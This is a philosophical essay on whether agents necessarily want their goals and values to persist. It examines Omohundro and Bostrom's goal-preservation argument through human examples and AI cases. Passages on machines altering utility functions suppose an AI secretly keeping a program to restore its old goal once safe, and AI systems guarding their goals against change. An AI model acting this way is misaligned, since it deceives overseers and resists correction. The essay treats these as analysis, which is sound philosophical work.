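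Some critics suspect that the timing problem affects only extremely short-sighted agents, like the one that wants only to ring a bell this minute. Southan replies that it doesn't matter how far ahead the agent looks, because the argument isn't about any particular utility function. Southan thinks any real disagreement is about what it means to have a goal.

### What having a goal involves

Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and counts every non-instrumental goal as final because a superintelligent machine might not care about things the way people do.

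One critic objects that this leaves out desire. An employee who tells their boss they have a goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. On this view, a system has a goal only if something in it leads it to choose whatever it expects to achieve that goal, and the same thing would lead it to reject a plan to abandon the goal.

Some philosophers hold a related view, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to intend, desire or act. If so, an agent that never took any means to its supposed goal wouldn't have that goal. But a tendency needn't operate every time. Marian paints for a whole day, so she plainly has the goal of painting the wall, even if she then carelessly fails to press the button.

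The critics could go further and say that nobody has a goal unless they judge the whole future by it. An agent would then have reason to keep any goal that it will need later. But this is the definitional version of the necessity claim, and it fits some goals much better than others. Someone who plans to have soup for lunch doesn't usually see it as a loss if she no longer wants soup by noon, yet we would still say that she had planned to have it.

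So the definitions don't settle whether giving up a goal is irrational for every agent. An agent that judges the future by its present goal, and whose goal is for something to happen later, makes a mistake if it gives up that goal and gets nothing in return. Omohundro and Bostrom have this kind of agent in mind. An agent whose goals concern only the period in which it holds them would not be making that mistake, and Southan and colleagues are right that means-rationality alone doesn't rule out such agents.

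### Rationality from one day to the next

The dispute about Marian is part of a wider one over whether rationality places any requirements on how our attitudes at different times fit together. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for someone at a time depends only on their state of mind then. Michael Bratman, by contrast, has argued that rationality requires our intentions to be somewhat stable over time. Luca Ferrero has asked whether any such requirement is truly diachronic, meaning that it concerns attitudes across time and can't be reduced to what rationality requires at each moment.

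Time-slice rationality might seem to support Southan and colleagues. If rationality imposes no requirements across time, Marian can't be irrational merely because she wants a blue wall one day and not the next. If a head injury had made her lose her goal, nobody would call her irrational.

However, the critics don't need a requirement of rationality that spans different times. On the first day, Marian wants the wall to be blue, believes that it won't be unless she presses the button, and decides not to press it. All of this is in her mind at once, so a time-slice theorist can call her irrational without considering the second day. Southan and colleagues, by contrast, appeal to what she will want later to excuse what she does now. On the time-slice view, her later goals can't excuse her directly, because she can take account only of what she now believes about them.

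Hedden also holds that our beliefs about our own attitudes at other times should matter to us in the same way as our beliefs about other people's attitudes. Suppose Marian has hired a painter who will come on the second day only if she rings to confirm. If she wants the wall to be blue and doesn't ring, she has made a mistake, but the painter does nothing wrong by staying at home. On Hedden's view, Marian's later self, like the painter, does nothing wrong by going for a walk, but Marian was still wrong not to press the button.

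It may also help to think of painting the wall as a single long action. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Sergio Tenenbaum uses the example of baking a cake. Someone baking a cake is already pursuing an end, and the principle of instrumental reasoning requires them to pursue sufficient means to it. But baking is a "gappy" action, because the baker can also do things that aren't means to the cake, such as reading the newspaper while it is in the oven. Similarly, Marian can stop painting to have lunch, and she can put off pressing the button as long as she will have another chance. If she lets the last chance go by while she is still supposed to be painting the wall, that is more than a gap, because she has stopped taking sufficient means to what she is doing.

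If there were also a requirement like Bratman's, an agent might be irrational to drop a goal even when its attitudes are coherent at every moment. Marian could then be irrational if she changed her mind for no reason at the instant she decided not to press the button. But this would be a requirement of stability, not of taking means to ends, so Omohundro and Bostrom would have to add it to their argument.

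### How much depends on the answer

Southan describes the paper's target as narrow, since there could be reasons to expect machines to preserve their goals even if instrumental rationality doesn't require it. People often judge the future by what they care about now, current AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds it plausible that we will build such machines. But this is a prediction about the machines people are likely to make, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom want a conclusion that holds even for minds quite unlike any we know.

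Even if the critics are right that Marian is irrational not to press the button, it doesn't follow that agents necessarily want their values to endure. She is still an agent with a goal, and she doesn't want that goal to last. Her mistake, if it is one, also depends on nobody else finishing the wall. If her sister had promised to paint the other half, Marian could want a blue wall just as much, leave the button alone and lose nothing she cared about.

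## Values that permit or welcome their own replacement

Many agents can drop a goal without making a mistake, because of what the goal is or what they gain by dropping it. This is true even if the critics of the timing problem are right, in which case Marian does make a mistake when she drops hers.

### Goals that need no future

A man who wants to vote before the polls close at ten has no more use for that goal once he has voted or the polls have closed. A deadline does more to end an agent's use for a goal than a modest target does. Bostrom points out that an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips might make them and then keep checking that it has 32 good ones. Each check would be worth less than the last, but an agent with nothing better to do would still have a use for its goal. If it wanted 32 paperclips on the desk at noon, it might still find a faulty one at one o'clock, but it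 would be too late to replace it.

A goal can also concern only what the agent is doing now. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) distinguishes two ways a doctor might aim to do the best for her patients. This is an *action-aim* if she is disposed to do what is best for her current patients, and an *outcome-aim* if she is disposed to act so that she does the best for her patients over the rest of her career. If she has only the action-aim, she will do what is best for today's patient even if this costs her the money for equipment that would do more good later.

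Suppose that treating today's patient will be so harrowing that she will never care about patients again. The outcome-aim gives her a reason to hold back for the sake of later patients, but the action-aim doesn't, so she can be devoted to her patients without wanting her devotion to last. Adams says that many philosophers who don't judge acts by their consequences would tell her to put today's patient first if enough was at stake.

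Some preferences matter only while someone has them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it, and he hated it. This is funny because he hates broccoli for its taste. If he came to like it, eating it would be a pleasure, so he has no reason to protect his loathing. Gandhi could similarly say that if he took the pill he would kill people, and he hates killing. His reason is a serious one, because he objects to killing whether or not it would upset him.

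Other preferences lie between these two. Pettigrew describes Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but has heard from other writers that this wish will probably fade once she finishes. He thinks it would be rational for her to write it anyway. Her wish matters beyond the time she has it, because it gives her a reason to bring about something she probably won't value much when it arrives. But she only needs to keep the wish until she finishes the novel.

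Finally, an agent may want something that other people will take care of. A villager who wants to hear the church bells every Sunday can lose interest without putting the ringing at risk if there is a waiting list to become a ringer. But the bells would fall silent if all the ringers lost interest at once, so a defender of the necessity claim could say that she still wants her value to persist, though not necessarily in her. An astronomer who wants a comet to return in seventy years, however, doesn't need anyone to keep wanting it, because the comet will return anyway.

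These cases refute the claim that agents *always* want their values to persist, unless none of these people really has a value. That might be plausible for the man who hates broccoli, but it is much less plausible for the doctor.

### Agents that gain by changing

An agent can also have a long-term goal and still do well to give it up, because others will treat it better if it does or because the goal is costly to keep. Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

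- *Social signalling.* If other agents can see its goals, they may use them to predict what it will do. An agent might miss out on a good bargain because its partners don't trust it to do its part. It could then adopt the keeping of its commitments as a final goal, and let them check that it has done so.
- *Social preferences.* Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
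- *Preferences about its own values.* The agent that wants to be moved by compassion has to change if compassion doesn't move it yet.
- *Storage costs.* Every part of a utility function takes some memory or processing. If a part is costly to keep and unlikely ever to make a difference, the agent has reason to delete it.

The last of these gives the book lover who will never come across a clay tablet a reason to drop her views about clay tablets, if keeping those views has any downside for her.

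Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the idea of social signalling for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with general abilities like a person's. They give three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where such a machine wants to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
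2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

A machine far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't meet the second condition, so it would probably keep its goals. For a weaker machine, changing its goals may be the only way to make a believable promise. In one example, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, it gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine ends up worse off than if it could have committed itself. If it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its word has very low utility, she can believe the promise.

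An agent can also change its values to become a tougher bargainer. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has made itself hate getting less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both have done this, both will get nothing.

Miller and colleagues also imagine an alliance between a machine that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. Suppose they would make 100 of each by working separately and 150 of each by pooling their factories. But once they pool them, either machine could seize everything and make 280 of its own product and none of the other's. The paperclip machine would rather have 280 paperclips than 150, so the thumbtack machine won't join.

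They can solve this by both openly adopting the same utility function, which gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. Staying in the alliance is then worth ½ × 150 + ½ × 150 = 150 to the paperclip machine, while seizing the factories is worth only ½ × 280 = 140. It therefore stays, and the result is 50 more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal.

One good change can lead to another that is disastrous by the original goal. In the story, the allies unexpectedly meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens them with war unless they adopt its values. Suppose a war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the allies' shared utility function, war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 200, so they give in. The machine that originally wanted only paperclips now wants to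 get rid of them, even though each change it agreed to was best by the goals it had at the time.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip machine should have agreed to the first change only if it also made itself refuse any later change that was worse when judged by its original goal. Its ally would have wanted some protection too, because a partner that values thumbtacks is of little use if the next change could easily erase that value.

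An agent would do even better if it could get others to trust it without really changing. It might hide a program in itself that would restore its old goal once it was safe to do so. But if it has really changed, it won't want its old goal back, so Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources looking for such programs. An agent that willingly gives up one goal may therefore guard the next one carefully. This fits the claim that agents usually want to preserve their goals, even though the original goal didn't survive.

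They expect machines' goals to change most where many equally advanced machines compete to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the machines fail to agree on limits. Giving more weight to treating its allies well, for instance, would make a machine a more attractive ally. To match its rivals, each machine would have to keep adding weight to goals that help it compete, until it gave almost none to whatever it originally wanted. A machine that wanted to make paperclips and refused to change would die, so keeping its goal wouldn't get it many paperclips either.

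### Theories that tell people not to believe them

A value can also imply that its holder should give it up entirely. As Adams explains, Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that we ought to try to stop people from believing it.

What Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory might permit or favor its own replacement. It holds that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that their own life go as well as possible. Suppose a woman accepts this and never does anything she expects to be worse for her. She may well be less happy than people who care deeply about their work or friends, and others may notice what she is like and stop trusting her. If so, the theory implies that she should try to become someone who is sometimes willing to make sacrifices. And if she can't love her friends for their own sake while believing that her own good is the only rational aim, it implies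 that she should try to stop believing that too.

Once she has changed, she will sometimes put a friend's good before her own. Each of these sacrifices is a loss by her old standard, but she would have lost more by having no real friends. She might prefer to keep her old aim in reserve, in case her new friends treat her badly. But if keeping it would spoil the friendships, that same aim gives her a reason to lose it completely.

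Parfit discusses a similar possibility for consequentialism, the view that the ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. He thinks a world of people who only ever tried to do the most good would probably be worse than one in which people had some other firm dispositions, such as a refusal to kill even when they believe killing would have better results. Perhaps consequentialists should therefore want people to believe in some other morality. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, was inclined to think the theory shouldn't be public. Parfit is inclined to disagree, but he argues that a theory could be true even if we ought to make sure that nobody believed it.

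Adams thinks this can't be so for a theory of right and wrong. A fact about nuclear physics can be true even if it would be dangerous to publish. But when we call an act morally wrong, part of what we mean is that people should generally discourage it publicly as wrong. He says that having to hide consequentialism would be a reason to think it wasn't really a theory about moral right and wrong.

Even if he is right about morality, the necessity claim is about what agents want. Someone can want the world to go as well as possible, whether or not this makes them a moral theorist. If they learn that the world would go better if everyone, including them, forgot that aim, then wanting the aim to be realised gives them a reason to want it to disappear.

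### Changes that people welcome

The agents discussed so far could fully understand their reasons to change in terms of the values they already had. People often welcome changes that they can't understand as well in advance.

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term *aspiration* for one way that people work to acquire new values. Suppose someone takes a poetry class because she suspects she is missing something. She doesn't yet love poetry, so she can't fully see why it is worth loving, but she has some idea of what her teacher sees in it and wants to come to love it too. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person can't yet fully grasp.

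Some people have less control than this over how their values change. L. A. Paul has written about *transformative experiences*, such as having a child, which can change a person's values in ways that are hard to imagine beforehand. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) gives emigration as another example, because emigrants tend to adopt some of the values of the people around them.

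A person can welcome a new value without giving up an old one. The poetry student can go on loving everything she loved before. But a new value often lowers an old one in the person's ranking. Pettigrew noticed that after becoming parents, some of his friends liked their own friends no less but would rather spend time with their child.

He also gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and can't see the point of frivolity. Giang still wants to value seriousness, but he wishes he valued it slightly less and frivolity a little more. He thinks he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail.

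### Choosing for several selves

If a choice will change what someone values, should they judge it by their present values or by the ones they will have later? Pettigrew thinks they should give some weight to both, and sometimes to their past values as well. He treats a person as a group of selves, in which the present self makes decisions on behalf of the others. The value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(s) Σ αᵢUᵢ(s).

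The first sum is over every possible state *s* of the world. A state includes what the person values at different times, as well as what happens around them. P(s) is how likely the person now thinks *s* is if they do *a*. The second sum is over their past, present and future selves. Uᵢ(s) is how highly self *i* values what happens in *s*, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and can differ from state to state.

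One of his characters, Aneri, has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work, which suits the conservation job. The police would give her very little freedom, but she would probably come to value conformity more and be slightly happier with her work than she would have been in conservation. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that police work will change her values in this way, and that her selves value the outcomes as follows:

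| Outcome | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, and her values change | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Police, and her values stay the same | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Conservation | 7 | 8 | 8 |

If her past self gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two get 0.4 each, joining the police is worth 5.6 if her values change and 3.6 if they don't. Its expected value is 0.9 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 5.4. Conservation is worth 7.8, so she should choose it. If her past and present selves share the remaining weight equally, she should join the police only if her future self's weight is above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, both jobs are worth 7.95.

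The method works only if we can measure the values of different selves on the same scale. Pettigrew discusses this problem at length. The method also leaves a lot of freedom in setting the weights. *Open for Debate* compares a person's obligations to their other selves with moral duties. Future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves must get some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Within these limits, it can be rational for a person to adopt a child even if they don't currently want to.

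On this view, rationality doesn't require an agent to judge the future only by its present values, which challenges a main premise of the argument for goal preservation. But Pettigrew doesn't want us to ignore our present values either. He asks what it would mean to value something if you were happy to change your values radically whenever the new ones would be better satisfied. He also thinks we need some way to escape our present values so that we don't become parochial. Giving weight to both present and future selves is meant to allow for both concerns.

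Endorsed value change needs the support of the values someone has before the change. Their approval afterwards isn't enough. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait. This is a bad reason not to wait, because her approval would come only from the values she has after the change.

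### Can anyone keep the same values?

People may not be able to keep their values exactly as they are, even if they want to. Nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so we all meet situations we have never considered and have no settled attitude to. A new form of contraception or way of travelling can raise questions that nobody can answer from their existing values. We then have to extend our values, make them more precise or adopt new ones.

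A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or she might come to believe in a strong state that can keep the peace. If she could have gone either way, her early feelings didn't settle which values she would hold as an adult. This counts against the reply that her new values were there all along and only needed the right occasion to emerge. That reply also wouldn't help us predict which values she would come to hold.

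This argument describes what happens to people's values, and someone could change a great deal and hate it. Still, the argument makes the wish to keep all of one's values unchanged look rather impractical. If someone's values don't tell her what to do in a new situation, protecting them from change won't help her decide.

In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2019) argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world might also revise its final goals. He opposes what he calls the predominant view, that an artificial agent can't rationally do this. He claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone could build one today.

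Part of his argument is that how an agent understands a goal depends on how it understands everything else. Suppose engineers tell a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it is about to use up all the remaining paper and people. It has to decide whether a bent piece of wire that nobody can use is still a paperclip. If it decides the wire isn't one, it will stop, even though its instructions haven't changed. Defining the goal in technical terms wouldn't solve the problem permanently, because those terms depend on scientific theories that the machine might discover are wrong.

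He also argues that a machine with general intelligence would understand that a goal needs the support of some value or principle, and would give up a goal if it found no such support. But a machine could understand this and keep the goal anyway, just as the madman with the button might follow a lecture on ethics and still want to start a war. To give up an unsupported goal, the machine would also need to be ends-rational in Southan and colleagues' sense, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for great intelligence without that. Still, if an ends-rational machine is possible, that is enough to refute the claim that agents always want to keep their goals.

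Segerdahl (2022), writing about the article, has the impression that people in this debate take for granted that we should project the right image of ourselves onto future AI. Totschnig's side objects that others have used an image of today's machines instead of one of general human intelligence. Segerdahl asks whether finding the right image is a meaningful goal.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a computer science reply to Totschnig, distinguishes the fixed, measurable quantity that people often call an AI system's goal from goals in a more abstract sense. The distinction suggests that a machine could keep the same utility function while changing what we would naturally call its goals.

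### Is there always a deeper value that stays the same?

Defenders of the necessity claim can say something similar about people. Suppose a judge who has always believed in harsh punishment reads about its effects, thinks it over and comes to value mercy. Defenders could say that she always wanted to believe what is true about the good, and that this deeper value survived and made her willing to give up her belief in harshness.

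This may well be right in her case. It would explain why she was willing to listen to arguments but would refuse a pill that made her merciful overnight. We would also expect her to try to stay well informed and to avoid people who flatter her. If she did not care whether her change of heart came from evidence or from a pill, we would have reason to doubt that she had this deeper value.

It also works well for small matters of taste. Pettigrew describes preferring lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. He agrees that nothing important about the person's values has changed here. They want the pleasure of eating something nice all week, and only the flavour that gives it to them changes.

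But we can find a deeper value behind any change in values if we make the deeper value general enough. If someone comes to love poetry, we can say that she wanted pleasure all along and found a new way to get it. We could have said the same if she had come to love jazz or motor racing. Miller and colleagues likewise say that a machine that tampers with its internal success meter only ever wanted a high reading. As with the hedonistic agent, we would need other evidence of what the machine wanted.

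Acting on a very general value can also lead to the wrong choice. Pettigrew suggests that the most natural candidate for what Aneri values throughout is getting what she prefers or endorses at the time. If she valued only this, she should join the police because that would satisfy her slightly better, however much the job would change her. Likewise, Chinara would have no reason to write her novel, since she wouldn't get what she wanted while writing it and would no longer want it afterwards. Neither result fits how people seem to care about their lives.

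The deeper value may also change. Someone who prefers not to have children may approve of that preference, and later, as a parent, approve equally of preferring to have them. We could look for a still deeper value to judge between these two kinds of approval, but that value could change too, and Pettigrew warns that this could lead to an infinite regress.

A defender of the claim that agents necessarily want their values to endure might reply using Pettigrew's own method. If a person always gives each of their selves equal weight, their way of making decisions never changes, even though the values that go into it do. Pettigrew accepts that this is one version of his view. But a person could weigh their selves equally all their life without minding whether they would go on doing so, so the constancy of the method doesn't show that they want it to last.

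The judge might not want her deeper value to last either, depending on exactly what it is. Suppose she discovered that people do more good when they don't think about what is good. She would still want to think about it if her deeper value is to *believe* the truth about the good, but she may have reason to stop if it is for good to be done. The defender needs her deeper value to be the first of these.

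Appealing to a deeper value therefore helps when we can say in advance what the value is and which changes the agent would refuse for its sake. We can then find out whether a particular agent has it, and some agents will. But we have no reason to think that the doctor with only an action-aim has it, or the astronomer waiting for the comet. If we insist that they must have some deeper value they want to keep, but can't say what it is, nothing they did could count against the claim, and we couldn't use it to predict what they would protect.

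The deeper value may also preserve too little of what an agent cares about. A defender can reasonably say that the judge kept what she cared about most, and that she would have been worse off by her own standards if she had remained harsh. But someone who loves books usually wants to keep more than a love of whatever they will later think is good. Omohundro's agent resists the arsonist to protect both the books and its love of them, and it could lose both while still wanting to believe what is true about the good.

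## Whether caring about something includes wanting to go on caring

The villager who likes hearing church bells on Sundays might dislike the thought of losing interest in them, even though other people will keep them ringing. Some philosophers hold that an attitude like hers is part of caring about anything. If they are right, an agent wants its values to last even when keeping them serves no other goal.

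### Wanting to go on wanting

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* and *Getting It Right*, begins with a man who idly wants to flick away a crumb. He is willing to act on this desire but wouldn't mind if it vanished, so he doesn't care about the crumb. Someone who does care about something wants "to go on wanting it, at least until the goal has been reached". She feels it as a lapse if she neglects the desire, and she is disposed to refresh it if it starts to fade.

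Caring therefore involves a desire about a desire. Frankfurt thinks people can have such desires because they can step back from what is going on in their minds and approve or disapprove of it. A father might have a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves, and be horrified by it. He has the desire but doesn't identify with it, so according to Frankfurt it doesn't give him even a weak reason to act.

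The argument from this account to the necessity claim would go as follows:

1. To have a value is to care about something, and not just to want it.
2. To care about something is, in part, to want to go on wanting it.
3. Anyone who wants to go on wanting what they value wants that value to persist.
4. So anyone who has a value wants it to persist.

The philosopher David Lewis offered a different analysis in a paper first published in 1989. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, and his answer is that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. This suggests a similar argument:

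1. To value something is to desire to desire it.
2. Anyone who desires to desire something desires to go on desiring it.
3. Anyone who desires to go on desiring what they value wants that value to persist.
4. So anyone who values something wants that value to persist.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. A man at a concert might want to love the symphony his friend loves, and want this for its own sake, without minding whether he still loves it next week. Frankfurt's definition of caring includes wanting to go on caring, but an argument from Lewis's analysis has to add this as a separate premise.

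The third premise is a problem for both arguments because wanting a desire to last isn't quite the same as wanting to go on caring. On Frankfurt's account, caring consists of a desire and a commitment to that desire. Suppose a runner has to work at keeping his desire to run. He might be delighted if it became a craving that never needed his attention, although he would then have the desire without the commitment. The difference is just as clear on Lewis's analysis, where valuing something means desiring to desire it. A person can want the simpler desire without necessarily wanting to go on valuing the thing. A defender could say that people who want to keep a desire will also want to keep whatever protects it. That is often true, but it repeats the instrumental argument.

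### Loves, griefs and causes

Suppose Ruth loves a man who treats her with contempt, and she wishes she didn't love him. Frankfurt counts love as a kind of caring and says that we can't start or stop loving just by choosing to. Philip Quinn, reviewing *The Reasons of Love*, reports that Frankfurt also allows for a person with a divided will, who loves something but doesn't want to love it.

If Ruth's will is divided because she both wants and doesn't want to go on loving this man, she is no counterexample to the second premise. We might believe her will is divided if she kept his letters and reread them whenever her love began to cool. But suppose she burns the letters and is relieved whenever she realises she hasn't thought about him all day. Then she shows no sign of wanting her love to last, but she might still rush to the hospital if he fell ill.

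Ruth seems to have all four marks of love that the review of *The Reasons of Love* lists: she is concerned for his good for its own sake, nobody else would do in his place, she suffers when things go badly for him, and she can't simply decide to stop. This counts against the reply that she no longer loves him and is only troubled by a desire, like the father with his impulse. A defender could exclude her more easily using Lewis's analysis, on which she doesn't value his good if she doesn't desire to desire it, however much she loves him. But the argument would then cover only the attachments that people endorse, and would leave out some of their strongest ones.

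Grief is less of a problem for Frankfurt. A widower may expect and hope that his grief will fade, but he can want the pain of losing his wife to end without wanting to stop caring about her. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) observes that bereaved people often feel strongly that they must not forget the dead. He also discusses the philosopher Dan Moller, who cites evidence that people recover surprisingly well from losing a partner. Moller thinks we have reason to regret this resilience because it shows that we fail to register how much the people we love are worth. A widower who shares that regret wants some of his caring to last. Another widower might hope to care a little less about his wife so that he can love someone else, and it would be harsh to conclude that he doesn't care about her now.

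Lena is nineteen and practises the cello for six hours a day. She expects to care much less about music by forty, and she doesn't mind. Her love of music is unlike the wish to flick away a crumb, since she would be upset to lose it tonight and would try to revive it if it flagged before a concert. She seems to have the commitment Frankfurt describes, but only for a while. His phrase about reaching the goal doesn't explain why her commitment should end, because loving music isn't a goal she could reach.

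A defender might say that Lena wants her love of music to last but has accepted that it won't. We could test this by offering her a harmless way to keep it for life. If she refused because she would rather leave room for whatever she comes to care about later, she wouldn't want it to last indefinitely. We would then have to say either that she doesn't care about music or that caring requires only a wish to go on caring for some time. The second is much more believable, but it shows only that agents want their values to last for some time.

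An activist who campaigns against child labour may hope that one day nobody will need to campaign. This fits Frankfurt's account well, since the activist wants to go on wanting the change until it happens. Even after the campaign ends, he may still want people to think that children shouldn't work in mines. If the mines started hiring children again, he would want somebody to object. But if the danger had gone for good, and people had forgotten that children ever worked in mines, he might be entirely happy with that, even though nobody would have a view on the matter. If so, he wanted the conviction to last only for an instrumental reason, as a safeguard.

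The first premise is also open to dispute. Frankfurt says that nonhuman animals and small children follow their strongest impulses without any interest in what sort of creature that makes them. On his account, they can't care about anything, since they have no desires about their desires. *Five Theses About Caring* argues that animals can care, that to care is to value, and that caring can't be reduced to desire. If that is right, a dog that pines for its owner values something without any attitude toward its own devotion. Frankfurt could reserve the word "caring" for what reflective people do, but then the necessity claim would cover only agents that can reflect on their desires.

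### The asteroid and the last generation

The commitment Frankfurt describes is to a person's own desires, so it doesn't give the person a reason to want anyone else to hold their values after they die. Scheffler's lectures, which later became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, are about this period. By "the afterlife" he means the lives that other people will lead after we are dead.

He thinks valuing something normally involves believing that it is valuable, being prone to various emotions about it, thinking those emotions are deserved, and treating some facts about it as reasons to act. He doesn't define valuing in terms of desires about desires, but he adds that being committed to the persistence of our values is part of what makes them ours, even though they may change anyway.

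In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, we know that we will live out a normal life but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He expects that few of us would be indifferent to this just because we wouldn't be there to see it. Many projects would also seem less worth pursuing. Someone looking for a cure for cancer might see little point in continuing, because success may be a long way off and even an immediate cure would help people only briefly. Yet researchers happily do this work now, knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure, so the prospect of everyone else's death might discourage them even though the prospect of their own does not.

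The asteroid would also kill the people we love, which could explain much of our horror. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody needs to die early in this infertility scenario, but humanity will end once everyone now alive has died. He finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do, perhaps including reading novels and eating good food. He calls this the afterlife conjecture. A review of Scheffler's book in Boston Review calls such a reaction demoralization.

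If the conjecture is true, in some respects it matters more to us that people we will never know are born than that we ourselves survive. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and nobody treats this as a crisis. Scheffler doubts that people in the infertile world would despair only because they had expected humanity to continue, or only because nobody would look after them in old age. He thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would probably be no more confident, and that robot carers probably wouldn't solve the problem.

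Scheffler allows for exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably still matter a great deal to them. He also thinks we seem to need humanity to last only for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us, not forever. He admits that all of this is conjecture about how people would react, and by "we" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes.

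### What would explain these reactions?

Scheffler thinks our reactions to these scenarios reveal several features of our outlook:

- We care about things other than our own experiences, since we won't experience what happens after we die.
- We don't care only about getting the best consequences. Few of us would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture before deciding whether to be dismayed.
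- We are conservative about what we value, in the sense that we want it to last. He sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting to preserve it.
- We want a personal relation to the future. It comforts us to think of the world after our death as a party we had to leave early, where we would still know people or feel at home.

The last two come closest to a wish for our values to persist. Scheffler thinks traditions serve both, because people who join a tradition help to preserve what they value and can think of their successors as sharing their values.

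In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) argues that agents without any of these features would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity survives. An agent who thought that only experiences had value could be distressed by what the last generation would experience. One who cared only about consequences could want humanity to continue because more good lives would make the world better. This reason would disappear if the lives to come were bad enough, but Cholbi thinks any reasonable person would take that into account.

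Cholbi also considers people whom the philosopher Galen Strawson calls Episodics. They know they are the same human being from year to year, but they have little sense that their present self existed in the past or will exist in the future. Cholbi thinks such people have no wish for a personal relation to the future, but they can still hope that humanity will survive because the world will be better for it.

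The appeal to experiences works better for the asteroid scenario than for the infertility scenario, where nobody has to die early and much of the last generation's misery would be the dismay that Scheffler wants to explain. The appeal to consequences works for both scenarios, but it explains why we would regret the loss of future people better than why we would lose interest in our own work. A physicist could be sorry that billions of good lives won't happen and still enjoy trying to understand quantum mechanics. Cholbi therefore has a good case that hoping for humanity's survival doesn't show that we want our values to last, but it is less clear that he has explained why we would be demoralized.

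Cholbi's reply about conservatism bears more directly on the necessity claim. He thinks someone who says she values a thing but doesn't want to preserve it needn't be misunderstanding what valuing is. For example, childhood may be a valuable stage of life, but it would be misguided to want to remain a child for ever. It would be much stranger to want to preserve something and not value it. So it seems to be part of the concept of wanting to preserve a thing that one values it, but the necessity claim requires that valuing a thing include wanting to preserve it.

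The childhood example may not be decisive, because a mother who values childhood can want there to be happy children long after her own son has grown up, which is a way of wanting childhood to last. But Scheffler says only that valuing *normally* involves seeing reasons to preserve something. He allows that there may be very special cases in which someone values a thing and doesn't care whether it outlasts the moment.

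### Whose future, and whose values?

Even if valuing something always included wanting *it* to last, it wouldn't follow that people want to go on valuing it. A forest, like the books in the silent library, can survive with nobody left to admire it. Scheffler moves between preserving what we value and preserving our values, and for traditions the difference matters little. A tradition of choral singing consists partly of people who care about singing, so it can't last unless some people go on caring. A forest needs its admirers only if they are what protects it from loggers.

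We also need to separate the survival of humanity from the survival of our values. In the infertility scenario the two end together, because nobody will be left to hold human values once the last people die. Scheffler raises the issue in a footnote. If we want someone to share our values and carry on our traditions, then nonhuman persons who did so might serve just as well as human beings, and human beings who didn't would not give us what we want.

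He thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values, but we also want humanity to survive, even though we know that its values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always welcome. He doubts that a new species of person would seem just as good to us as our own, though it might be some consolation.

Projects vary widely in how much they depend on future people sharing their values. The cancer researcher needs future patients, but those patients needn't be interested in medical research. A philosopher writing about justice needs readers who care enough about justice to open the book. A monk who wants his order to continue needs successors who share his faith, and a world of happy unbelievers would not give him what he wants. The monk may be the clearest example of someone who wants a value to persist after his death, but most projects that need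 a future don't need future people to share their values.

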